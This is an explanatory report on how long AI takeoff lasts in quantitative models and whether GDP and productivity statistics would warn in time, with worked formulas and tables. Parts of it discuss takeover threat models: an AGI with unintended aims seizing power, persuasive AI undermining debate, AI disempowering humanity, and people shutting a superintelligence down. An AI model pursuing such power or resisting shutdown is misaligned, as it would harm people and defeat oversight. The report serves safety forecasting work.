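# How long AI takeoff lasts in quantitative models, and whether economic data would show it in time

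## What is being timed, and what would count as an economic warning?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) would pass from roughly human ability at intellectual work to abilities far beyond any person's. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, part of a textbook from a French AI-safety centre, distinguishes how long this period lasts (takeoff speed) from when it begins (timelines). It also separates both from continuity, which is whether progress runs smoothly or in jumps; a smooth takeoff could still be over within months. The length matters mainly because it affects what people could do in the meantime. If faults in AI systems come to light over several years, developers can correct them in the next version and governments can legislate, but over several weeks they can do very little.

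Published models of AI takeoff give durations from a few months to more than ten years. Some people hope that economic statistics would give warning, since an AI able to transform the world ought to raise growth first. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo rejects a version of this argument that he says he has heard, which is that transformative AI must be at least five years away because otherwise AI would already be adding to world output. Testing this inference requires comparing several durations, and forecasters do not all measure them from the same starting point.

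### The milestones

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence by how long it took. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom called the transition slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. CeSIA's textbook describes a slow takeoff as one of months or years, so a three-year transition is moderate by Bostrom's definition and slow by CeSIA's. Giving the number of months between two named milestones is safer than using these labels.

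Tom Davidson, working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, chose an earlier starting point. The main measure in Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) runs from when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily take over all of them, which Davidson calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* defines these terms. Cognitive tasks include the mental part of manual jobs, such as a plumber's choice of how to fix a fault, and each task is weighted by what people earn from doing it. "Readily" means that adapting the work to AI would be profitable and that organisations could do it within a year if they made it a priority. Fully automating a task also requires enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does it.

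Davidson's takeoff therefore ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins, with Davidson treating the time from AGI to superintelligence as a separate and probably short interval. Davidson's forecasts also depend on which tasks are counted. Davidson gave about a 25% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in under a year when counting tasks across the world economy, but only about 10% when counting tasks within AI research and development. The chances differ because AI will probably take over AI research before it takes over the wider economy. By the time AI could do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work, it could already do more than a fifth of the research, so progress would be faster from the start of the interval.

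More recent forecasts tie the start of takeoff to events inside an AI company. The milestones in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) begin with the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI developer. People would still decide which experiments to run and what the results mean, a skill the group calls research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also matches the best human at research taste, which makes human researchers obsolete in AI software research. Superintelligence (ASI) is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by a margin the group sets at twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. The group says its model translates research ability into general ability only very roughly, so its dates for ASI are less certain than its dates for AC.

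The time from AC to ASI is longer than the time from SAR to ASI because it includes a period in which human researchers still do essential work.

### Decisive capability

A warning helps only if it comes before AI reaches decisive capability, the level of ability beyond which people could no longer change the outcome by reacting. Superintelligence may therefore not be the right endpoint for judging whether a warning comes in time. The term adapts an idea from Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, which describes a "point of no return" when people working to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so.

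That point could come early. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a superhuman system is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to make such systems safe and rivals will soon finish their own. A takeover might then take years, but it would already be too late to prevent it. In a second example, fairly weak AI earns so much money that political opposition defeats every attempt to slow its development. In a third, AI that is far from superintelligent and good at little except persuasion has damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the danger seriously.

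Davidson guesses that AI will be able to perform more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity. If so, AI would gain this decisive capability late in the rise from 20% to 100% of tasks, but it could still do so before AGI, and therefore before ASI. ASI could also come before decisive capability, because people might still be able to restrict a superintelligent system or shut it down for some time.

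Bostrom's older notion of a decisive strategic advantage is narrower, since it describes one actor with a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". People could lose the ability to correct course without anyone being able to dominate. Kokotajlo adds that people may lose influence gradually over several years, in which case any single date for decisive capability is a simplification. A single date is still useful because comparing durations requires an end point.

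### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson's report distinguishes capability takeoff, how fast AI abilities improve, from impact takeoff, how fast their effects on the world grow. The rise from 20% to 100% of tasks is part of capability takeoff because it concerns what AI could readily automate, whether or not any firm has installed it. Impact takeoff could be slower or faster than capability takeoff. Regulation, caution and physical bottlenecks might keep very capable systems out of most workplaces for decades. Or adoption might speed up as AI improves, so that the effects arrive over a shorter period than the abilities did. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation keeps AI out of the economy almost entirely until an AGI with aims its makers did not intend takes power by force.

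Economic statistics measure only AI's impact, but some definitions of takeoff use them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and Davidson also tracks how long annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%. These definitions are precise, and output correlates with strategically important factors such as military power. But Davidson warns that economic measures lag behind capabilities and may change only long after dangerous abilities exist. They can also understate those abilities. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold until physical capital or technology grows as well.

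Kokotajlo argues that faster growth and the point of no return are both effects of AI capabilities, but that each follows after its own delay and may depend on different capabilities. Speeding up the whole world economy probably takes AI that is cheaper than human workers, along with new products and factories. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to steer a political faction. Kokotajlo allows that growth could still speed up years before the point of no return. The order is therefore uncertain, and an economic warning is possible only under some orderings.

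### What the economic figures measure

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* defines gross domestic product (GDP) as the value of the goods and services produced in a country, minus the value of those used up in producing them. "Real" GDP leaves out changes in prices. Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. If an office produces the same work in half the hours, its labour productivity doubles but GDP stays the same, so AI could show up in productivity data without showing up in GDP. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports labour productivity for American businesses outside farming, which account for about 76% of GDP. It notes that output per hour also reflects investment, the use of capacity and the skill of managers.

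Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with a combined measure of inputs, chiefly labour and capital. If a firm raises output per hour only by buying more machinery, labour productivity rises but TFP may not change. TFP is therefore closer to what people mean by technical progress, but it depends on estimates of the capital stock and is published late.

All of these measures arrive with a delay. The United States measures GDP and labour productivity quarterly. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reported growth of 3.4% on 29 October, 29 days after the quarter ended. That figure was preliminary, and the bureau scheduled its next release for 25 November. Annual TFP data take much longer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* for 2025 on 20 November 2026, nearly eleven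 months after the year ended.

The quarterly growth rates are also annualised, so they show how much growth there would be if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year. A rate of 3.6% corresponds to a rise of about 0.9% within the quarter. An error of 0.25% in measured output or hours can therefore shift the annualised rate by about one percentage point.

### What counts as a warning

A warning here means data that would convince a careful analyst that the rate of growth has changed. A single striking figure is not enough, as recent US productivity data show. The first estimate of productivity growth for the third quarter of 2025 was a quarterly rate of 4.9%, but growth over the year was only 1.9%, according to The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds*. A government shutdown delayed the release until 8 January 2026, a hundred days after the quarter ended. In March, the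 Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised the quarterly rate to 5.2% after revising hours worked downwards. The next three quarters were evidence against reading that figure as the start of an AI boom.

| Quarter | Labour productivity growth, annualised | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, third | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| 2025, fourth | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 2026, first | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| 2026, second | 1.4% | 2.2% |
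| 2026, third | 3.6% | 2.1% |

The first four rows follow the September 2026 edition of *Productivity and Costs*. The latest quarterly rate comes from Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), and the yearly rate from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The yearly rate of 2.1% equals the average annual rate since 1947. The quarterly rate of 3.6% is not by itself evidence that the growth rate has changed, though AI may still be raising productivity, perhaps while something else holds it back.

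The growth shift is the change in the annual growth rate, in percentage points, that AI causes. Detecting a change in growth does not establish that AI caused it. Davidson argues that if GDP accelerates with no other compelling explanation, it would be reasonable to credit AI with most of the acceleration. Assuming this makes the test easier to pass, because in practice analysts would spend some time arguing about the cause.

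### The warning margin

The comparison between takeoff and the statistics comes down to one subtraction:

M = T − (L + D + P)

- T, the takeoff duration, runs from a stated starting milestone to a stated end point. For a warning the end point should be decisive capability, with ASI as a stand-in where forecasters offer nothing else.
- L, the deployment lag, runs from the same starting milestone to the onset of the growth shift. It is negative if the economy moves first.
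- D, the recognition delay, runs from that onset to the end of the period whose figures finally distinguish the shift from noise. It generally shrinks as the shift gets larger.
- P, the publication lag, runs from the end of that period to the release of its figures.

M is the warning margin, the time left between the convincing release and the end point. The formula was devised for this report and only keeps track of time. It contains no theory of AI or of the economy, and its result is only as reliable as the four durations used to calculate it. The warning is useful only if M exceeds the time needed to respond, which includes agreeing on a measure and putting it into effect.

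The timeline below uses round numbers, chosen for easy arithmetic and not as estimates.

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A developer builds an Automated Coder |
| 6 | AI begins to raise economic growth (L = 6) |
| 24 | The quarter ends whose figures settle the question (D = 18) |
| 25 | Statisticians release those figures (P = 1) |
| 36 | AI reaches decisive capability (T = 36) |

The margin is 36 − (6 + 18 + 1), or 11 months. That is enough warning for a government that can act in eight months, but not for one that needs eighteen. If decisive capability came at month 18 instead, the margin would be minus 7, meaning the convincing figures would appear seven months after it. If growth had also begun to rise a year before the Automated Coder, L would be −12, the figures would come out in month 7, and the margin would again be 11 months.

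The choice of starting milestone does not affect M, as long as T and L both start from it. Starting the clock six months earlier adds six months to each, and the additions cancel. If T is counted from SAR but L from AC, the margin comes out too small by the time between AC and SAR. Changing the end point, however, always changes M. If decisive capability arrives six months before ASI, a margin calculated to ASI is six months too long.

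## How long is takeoff in models driven by growing computing power?

Two of the most detailed models of takeoff start from computing power: Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Developers have made AI more capable largely by training it with more computation and better algorithms. Both models assume that a known amount of each is enough for a given ability, so they forecast when AI will gain that ability by forecasting the inputs. They also simulate world output, so they are relevant to the deployment lag L as well as the takeoff duration T.

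### The gap between partial and full automation

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures progress by the effective compute in the largest training run, meaning the biggest single computation that any developer uses to build an AI system:

effective compute = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Software here means the efficiency of algorithms relative to those of 2020. The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one basic arithmetic step on a chip. Effective compute rises twelvefold if algorithms become twice as efficient, chips do twice as much computation per dollar, and the budget triples.

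Davidson assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, with a central guess of 10³⁶ FLOP. AI that could readily perform only 20% of cognitive tasks would need less, and the ratio between the two requirements is called the effective-compute gap. Davidson's best guess for the gap is a factor of 10,000, which puts the 20% milestone at 10³² FLOP, but he considers anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million plausible.

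The evidence for these figures is weak. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 with about 300 times the computation of GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size would cross the gap, so the gap would be about five powers of ten. Comparing brain sizes gives a smaller figure. Among humans, a 10% larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points. Extrapolating that relationship a very long way gives 120 extra points for a brain ten times as large. A model ten times as large needs roughly 100 times the training computation, so the gap would be only two powers of ten.

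These estimates differ partly because the brain comparison treats intelligence as a single scale, while machines are often superb at some tasks and useless at others. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson points out that people may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, with methods that are far from able to automate the rest. If AI takes over the first fifth of today's tasks in a similar way, the gap between automating that fifth and automating everything is wide. The difficulty of automating part of a job narrows the gap. Firms normally need decades to reorganise work around a new technology. If AI improves faster than they can reorganise, a system that can readily take over a fifth of the work may already be close to doing all of it.

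### Crossing the gap

The duration of takeoff is roughly the size of the gap divided by the speed of crossing it:

duration in years ≈ gap in powers of ten ÷ powers of ten gained per year

Davidson first estimates the speed from human investment alone. Effective compute grows by about 0.7 powers of ten a year while developers can still devote a rising share of the world's chips to one training run. Once that share reaches its limit, growth falls to about 0.4. The average is about 0.5, so a gap of four powers of ten takes eight years to cross.

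If the speed doubles halfway across, the first two powers of ten take four years and the other two take two years, for a total of six years instead of eight. That saves only a quarter of the time, because the speedup doesn't shorten the first half. If the speed instead doubles after every power of ten, the four stages take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, or 3.75 years in total.

Acceleration also shortens the last stage of takeoff. Suppose AI reaches decisive capability when it can perform 85% of tasks, and each power of ten adds an equal share of tasks. That point comes 18 months before AGI at a constant speed of 0.5, but only about two months before AGI in the version that keeps doubling. Most of an accelerating takeoff passes while AI is still fairly weak, so a warning has to arrive then to be of much use.

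The speed depends on research. From historical data, Davidson estimates that each doubling of the total ever spent on software research produces about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Doubling the total spent on hardware research produces about five doublings of computation per dollar. Returns diminish because each doubling of the total costs as much as everything spent before it. If $10 billion has been spent on software research, the next 1.25 doublings of efficiency cost another $10 billion, and the 1.25 after that cost $20 billion.

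Spending therefore has to keep growing to sustain the same rate of progress. Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's potential when it can readily automate about 6% of tasks. Cumulative spending on software research then grows by 25% a year and software efficiency by 31%, so efficiency doubles every 2.2 years. With further bottlenecks included, human investment alone would take about 12 years to cross the gap in Davidson's central scenario.

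### When AI does part of the research

Partial automation raises output in two ways. If AI takes over half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of it. AI can also do far more of the automated work than people did, although the remaining human tasks limit how much this helps. When AI performs a fraction x of tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x) and, with Davidson's preferred setting for the bottleneck, at most 1/(1 − x)³.

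| Share of tasks AI performs | Smallest increase in output | Largest increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The same reasoning applies to research, with progress per year in place of output. Faster research raises effective compute sooner, which lets AI automate more tasks, including more research. Faster progress also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so some of the boost fades. By the time AI could automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, Davidson expects it to be doing 20% to 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, which would make that research about 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. The feedback cuts the central estimate of the whole gap from about 12 years to five.

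A shortage of machinery limits research less than output. Davidson guesses that with unlimited AGI but no additional machinery, hardware research would speed up about a hundredfold and output would rise four- to sixfold. For software research, the scarce physical input is computing power for experiments. AI research could therefore speed up much more than output.

### Davidson's durations

Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with different input values to allow for uncertainty in the inputs. The median takeoff, from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, lasted 2.9 years. Takeoff lasted under 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and over 12.5 years in another tenth. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the guide to the interactive version, gives a median of 3.6 years.

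The median is shorter than the five-year central scenario for two reasons. Davidson threw out combinations of inputs that implied AI was already automating more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which reduced the typical gap from 4 to 3.3 powers of ten. In many runs, AI also automated AI research earlier than other work.

Davidson then adjusted the results by judgement, adding about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff lasting under a year because a sudden jump in AI ability could cross even a wide gap quickly. Davidson also lengthened the other durations by about 30% to allow for delays in gathering data, putting AI to work in research and moving researchers to new tasks. The resulting probabilities are conditional on AGI arriving by 2100.

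| Tasks counted and training requirement | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| World economy, 10³⁶ FLOP | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| World economy, about 10³¹ FLOP | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| AI research and development, 10³⁶ FLOP | 10% | 30% | 70% |

The FLOP figures are Davidson's median training requirements for AGI with 2020 algorithms. A lower requirement shortens takeoff partly because the gap cannot be wider than the distance between today's largest training run and AGI. With a lower requirement, developers would also still be using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff began, and they could raise that share much faster than factories could make new chips. Davidson found it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years unless the requirement was at least 10³⁸ FLOP.

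However, takeoff can be long even when AGI arrives early. For a fixed training requirement, a wider gap brings AGI forward, because weaker systems start helping with research sooner. It also lengthens takeoff, because it brings the 20% milestone forward by more than it does AGI.

### GATE and the choice of investment

Davidson assumes how fast AI investment grows. In the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE) model, an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest. The planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital and AI to maximize the value people get from consumption over time. Spending on AI buys chips, hardware research and software research, which raise effective compute and so automate more tasks. Automation raises output, which pays for more investment.

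The paper *GATE* (2025) gives the growth rate of software efficiency as

growth rate = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

where S is the current level of efficiency, I is annual research spending and θ fits the equation to the present rate of progress. A larger φ means that discoveries become harder to find more quickly as software improves. A λ below 1 means that doubling the budget less than doubles the rate of progress, for instance because teams duplicate each other's work. If spending grows steadily, software efficiency eventually grows λ/φ times as fast. The default ratio is 1.25 for software and 5.2 for hardware, close to Davidson's estimates.

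Unlike a simple extrapolation, GATE limits software progress and makes rapid chip purchases more expensive. By default, software can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as in 2025, and progress slows as it approaches that limit. After a hundredfold improvement, which is halfway to the limit in powers of ten, the growth rate is half what the equation above would give. Chips also become more expensive when the planner buys many at once. With the default settings, chips cost about a third more than their ordinary price if the planner adds a tenth to the world's stock of AI chips in a year, and ten times the ordinary price if it doubles the stock.

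Epoch AI's documentation for its GATE model sets the effective compute needed for full automation at 10^36.5 FLOP. About 10% of tasks are automated when the simulation starts in 2025, and that share begins to rise at roughly 10^30.5 FLOP. Each further power of ten then adds about 15 percentage points. Going from 20% to 100% of tasks takes a little over five powers of ten, compared with four in Davidson's model. GATE also counts physical tasks, so its 20% milestone differs slightly from Davidson's. Developers can achieve part of the increase by running a trained system for longer on each problem. Each hundredfold increase in running time has about the same effect as a tenfold increase in training compute.

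The AI Futures Project reports that GATE reaches AGI in 2034 with its median settings. The simulation begins in 2025 with less than 20% of tasks automated, so the rise from 20% to 100% must take less than about nine years. Epoch AI says the economic gains build up over roughly a decade. Even under conservative assumptions about research, the world gathers enough effective compute within two decades to automate most tasks.

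Epoch AI advises against treating these results as precise predictions, and the investment figures show why. In GATE, spending on computing power may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level when the model came out. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that under the default settings the optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, while the largest commitments they could point to were about $500 billion. The model assumes a planner who knows that full automation is coming and pays for it in advance, but real investors don't have that knowledge. GATE is more useful for showing how growth depends on automation than for predicting when either will happen.

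### Output growth before full automation

In both models, output accelerates well before AI can do everything. The table shows the median results of Davidson's simulations, with the doubling times of output converted to annual growth in the last column.

| Years before AI could automate all cognitive tasks | Doubling time of software efficiency | Doubling time of world output | Annual growth of world output |
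|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 21.1 years | 3.3% |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 8.4 years | 8.6% |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 2.4 years | 33% |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.7 years | 170% |

Growth of 8.6% would be hard to overlook, because the five-year average of world growth last exceeded 5% in 1974, as Davidson notes in the *Takeoff speeds report*. The median simulation reaches the 20% milestone only 2.9 years before full automation, by which time output has been growing unusually fast for at least two years. The deployment lag L is therefore negative in this model. The comparison is approximate, because the medians for growth and takeoff come from different runs.

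In GATE, growth depends on how many tasks AI has automated. Under the default settings, Potlogea and Ho find that world output can grow by more than 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year when the share reaches 50% to 70%. Part of the reason is that if AI did half of all tasks in unlimited quantity and people moved to the other half, output could roughly triple even with no new ordinary capital. Over five years, that alone would be growth of about 25% a year.

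Potlogea and Ho also added three obstacles to slow growth in the model. Developers undervalue research whose benefits go to others, investors are unsure whether AI can ever automate more than 30% of tasks, and workers cannot move out of automated tasks. Even with all three obstacles, when AI had automated 40% of tasks, the economy was growing 12% a year, about the highest rate that East Asian economies reached in the twentieth century.

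Both models leave out most of the delay between what AI can do and what firms use it for. The economy would give plenty of warning if it followed their paths, but Davidson says the missing delays strongly suggest that the Full Takeoff Model's growth rates are too high. Potlogea and Ho call GATE's default growth rate of 23% in 2027 extremely unlikely, and acknowledge that the model omits the slow spread of technology and the robots that physical work would require. Recent American productivity growth is far slower than such a path would imply.

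Allowing for delays, Davidson expects the time between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to output and AI being able to kill everyone to be many years shorter than in the model. AI could plausibly gain the ability to kill everyone before it adds that much to output. Davidson also thinks that, if AI does what its makers intend, its actual use would take about ten years to grow from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, even if its ability to do those tasks grew that much within three.

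Both models also omit any speedup from AI in research outside AI and computing, such as work on new materials or medicines, which would raise growth further. This speedup could make an eventual boom larger, but it would help with early warning only if the discoveries reached production before AI reached decisive capability. The negative L in these models is best read as conditional on firms using AI almost as soon as it is profitable, in which case output accelerates before or near the 20% milestone.

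### What has changed since 2023

Davidson's original dates are now largely outdated. In the median simulation from 2023, AI became able to automate all cognitive tasks in 2043. Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson assumed, according to the AI Futures Project, and runs with the newer data give median AGI dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Davidson assumed that algorithms for training AGI would double in efficiency every 2.5 years, which was cautious even at the time, because most measurements in particular fields showed a doubling every one to two years. Davidson estimated that a less cautious figure would bring AGI forward by two to five years and shorten takeoff. GATE's default is a doubling every 16 months, and Epoch AI's documentation cites a median estimate of eight months for language models.

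The documentation uses a trend of about 0.5 powers of ten a year in training computation, and cites about 0.4 a year from better algorithms. Together these come to 0.9 a year, compared with 0.5 in Davidson's example. Dividing the gap by the growth rate, as before, a gap of four powers of ten would take about four and a half years, not counting any help from AI. It could take longer, because developers cannot keep raising their budgets or their share of the world's chips at recent rates.

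The length of takeoff still depends on the width of the gap, and faster growth in inputs is little evidence of that width, so the newer dates for AGI do not by themselves give a new duration. They do make high training requirements less likely, so Davidson's probabilities for a requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP are probably a better guide than the central ones. Using them would put the chance of a takeoff lasting under three years nearer 70% than 50%.

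### After full automation

These durations don't include the time from AGI to ASI, which Davidson's best guess puts at less than a year unless people deliberately slow down. By the time developers can train AGI, they should have enough chips to run enough copies to increase the mental work going into software research more than tenfold. Davidson estimates that human researchers were already doubling software efficiency roughly once a year, so the first doubling after AGI might take a month or less. The supply of chips could also be growing very quickly by then, because earlier AI would have helped to design and make them.

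This forecast is based on less modelling than the forecast for the rise from 20% to 100% of tasks, and Davidson says the period after AGI was not the main focus of the work. Software improvements might have become much harder to find by then, and research might have to wait for expensive experiments or months-long training runs. If AGI needed less than 10²⁸ FLOP to train, it could arrive before there were enough chips to run many copies. Davidson expects superintelligence within a year despite such obstacles.

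GATE offers no comparable estimate. Epoch AI warns that the model probably predicts poorly near full automation and after it. The only major benefit of training in GATE is automating more of the tasks that people do, so the planner stops training new systems once AI can do them all. Real developers would have a strong reason to continue if better AI could do things that no person can.

GATE also effectively rules out rapid software improvement while the rest of the economy carries on much as before. Potlogea and Ho explain that software efficiency could rise by several powers of ten within a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000% a year.

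## How long is takeoff if AI speeds up only its own software?

Other models allow for the rapid software progress that GATE effectively rules out. In these models, AI takes over the research that improves AI while the number of chips stays the same. New chip factories take years to build, but a developer can run a better algorithm on machines it already owns, so takeoff could be much shorter if software alone is enough to drive it. This kind of accelerating progress is called a software intelligence explosion.

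### The feedback loop

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) starts from AI that can do every task in AI research. Software here means everything in an AI system apart from the chips, including algorithms, training data and the tools that developers build around a trained model. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and they improve the software further. But each improvement takes more work than the last, so progress speeds up only if research capacity grows faster than the work needed for each improvement.

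A toy model shows how progress can slow down or speed up. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. Two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers then need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows down. If each doubling instead took less than twice as many papers as the last, progress would speed up.

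Now suppose that each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. Two researchers write the next three papers in 1.5 months, and every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The infinite series 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … adds up to only eight months. Real software has limits, so the doublings must stop at some point, but they might continue until AI is far more capable than any person.

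### How r sets the pace

The returns to software research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Eth and Davidson count an increase in an AI's capability as a doubling of efficiency if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would.

Suppose r stays constant and the research workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency. One doubling of software then takes 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, which means multiplying the total by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, but the workforce is twice as large. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives the ratio of one doubling time to the previous one:

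q = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, q is below 1. An unlimited series of doublings then has a finite total:

total time = first doubling time ÷ (1 − q)

If r is 2, for example, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes 0.71 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month, a figure Eth and Davidson use for illustration.

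| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Twenty doublings (about a million-fold) | Unlimited doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months | 164 months | No finite total |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months | 8.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months | 3.4 months | 3.4 months |

The run takes longer when r is 1.2 than when r is 2 because each doubling takes only 11% less time than the one before, instead of 29% less. As r approaches 1, this reduction approaches zero and the total time grows without limit. The total is 31 months when r is 1.05 and about 12 years when r is 1.01.

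However, decisive capability requires only a finite improvement, and the first ten doublings take about the same time whether r is slightly below or slightly above 1. They take 10.3 months at r = 0.99 and 9.7 months at r = 1.01. The threshold matters more for whether progress keeps accelerating after that.

Software progress can also be fast while it is slowing down. Eth and Davidson calculate that with an r of 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They consider this roughly comparable to recent yearly growth in AI capacity, which came partly from more and better chips. The projected software improvement would require no additional chips and would start with AI that could already automate AI research.

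### Simulating the explosion

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulate this loop in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation starts when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Those systems need not match the best human researchers, so the starting point falls between AC and SAR, probably nearer to AC. Computing power stays constant from then on.

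| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limits of software, at the recent pace of AI progress | 6 to 16 years | 11 years |
| Returns to parallel labour (p) | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

The initial speed-up comes from having far more research labour at once. Five AI researchers surveyed guessed that it would make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of about five. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from software and half from computing power, so a fivefold overall speed-up means a tenfold speed-up in software. When the survey respondents estimated separate benefits, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a factor of 28. A simple economic calculation gives 15. Davidson and Houlden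 chose a lower median because earlier AI systems would already have made some of the easier discoveries.

They start their estimate of r from Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for image-recognition software. They double it because more efficient training also makes more capable systems possible, then raise it by another 45% for improvements that developers make after the main training run, which gives about 4. They cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for algorithms that work only on larger machines. Finally, they cut it to 1.2 to allow for software being nearer its limits by 2030. With this many adjustments, modest errors could easily move r below 1.

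The distance to the limits is even harder to estimate. A person's learning up to adulthood takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, by a common estimate. If an AI that automates research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, matching human efficiency would cut training compute by four orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden allow for two to six. They add another four to ten because AI could learn from more and better data than a person sees, using algorithms without the brain's biological constraints. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

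The last input, p, corrects the assumption that twice as many researchers work twice as fast. Researchers duplicate each other's work and need computing power for experiments. With a p of 0.3, doubling the workforce makes progress only 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as fast. The ratio between doubling times becomes

q = 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

At the median values, each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last instead of 0.89, and an unlimited series of doublings takes about 29 times as long as the first one. Davidson and Houlden think software has recently doubled every three months, on a measure that includes gains in capability, so an eightfold speed-up cuts the first doubling to 11 days. If r stayed at 1.2, the whole series would take about 11 months.

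In the simulation r doesn't stay constant. It falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limits of software. With the median inputs, progress speeds up for a few powers of ten and then slows down. Across all the simulated inputs, the results are:

| Progress at recent rates | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
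| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Forethought rounds the one-year figures to 60% and 20%. They depend heavily on the initial speed-up. Three years of total progress correspond to six years of software progress, so a sixfold speed-up would fit them into one year even if progress never accelerated further. Forethought treats each doubling of the speed-up between 2 and 32 as equally likely, which gives a 60% chance of exceeding 6. Fitting ten years of total progress into one would take a speed-up of 20, and the chance of exceeding that is 17%. This constant-speed check gives almost the same figures as the simulation, so the runs that accelerate seem to offset those that slow down. For the first year, the size of the initial jump matters at least as much as whether r is above 1.

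The simulation ignores new chips, which would speed up progress. It also starts with a sudden jump. In a version where AI's contribution builds up over five years, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, but that version also assumes a higher r and more room for improvement.

### From compressed progress to superintelligence

The takeoff duration T depends on both the pace of progress, which the simulation gives, and how much progress separates an AI that automates research from ASI. Fitting three years of progress into one would therefore produce ASI within a year only if that gap is at most three years of progress at recent rates. Forethought's results give about a 60% chance of crossing a three-year gap within a year, and about a 20% chance for a ten-year gap.

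OpenAI went from GPT-2, which could barely write coherent text, to ChatGPT in three years, and from ChatGPT to its reasoning model o3 in another three. Six more years of progress would mean a million times as much effective compute. Forethought illustrates the possible effect with an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A company that began with 30,000 AIs doing research at the level of top human experts could end up with 30 million, thinking four times as fast as before. Each would be better than the best human expert by about three times as much as that expert is better than a median one.

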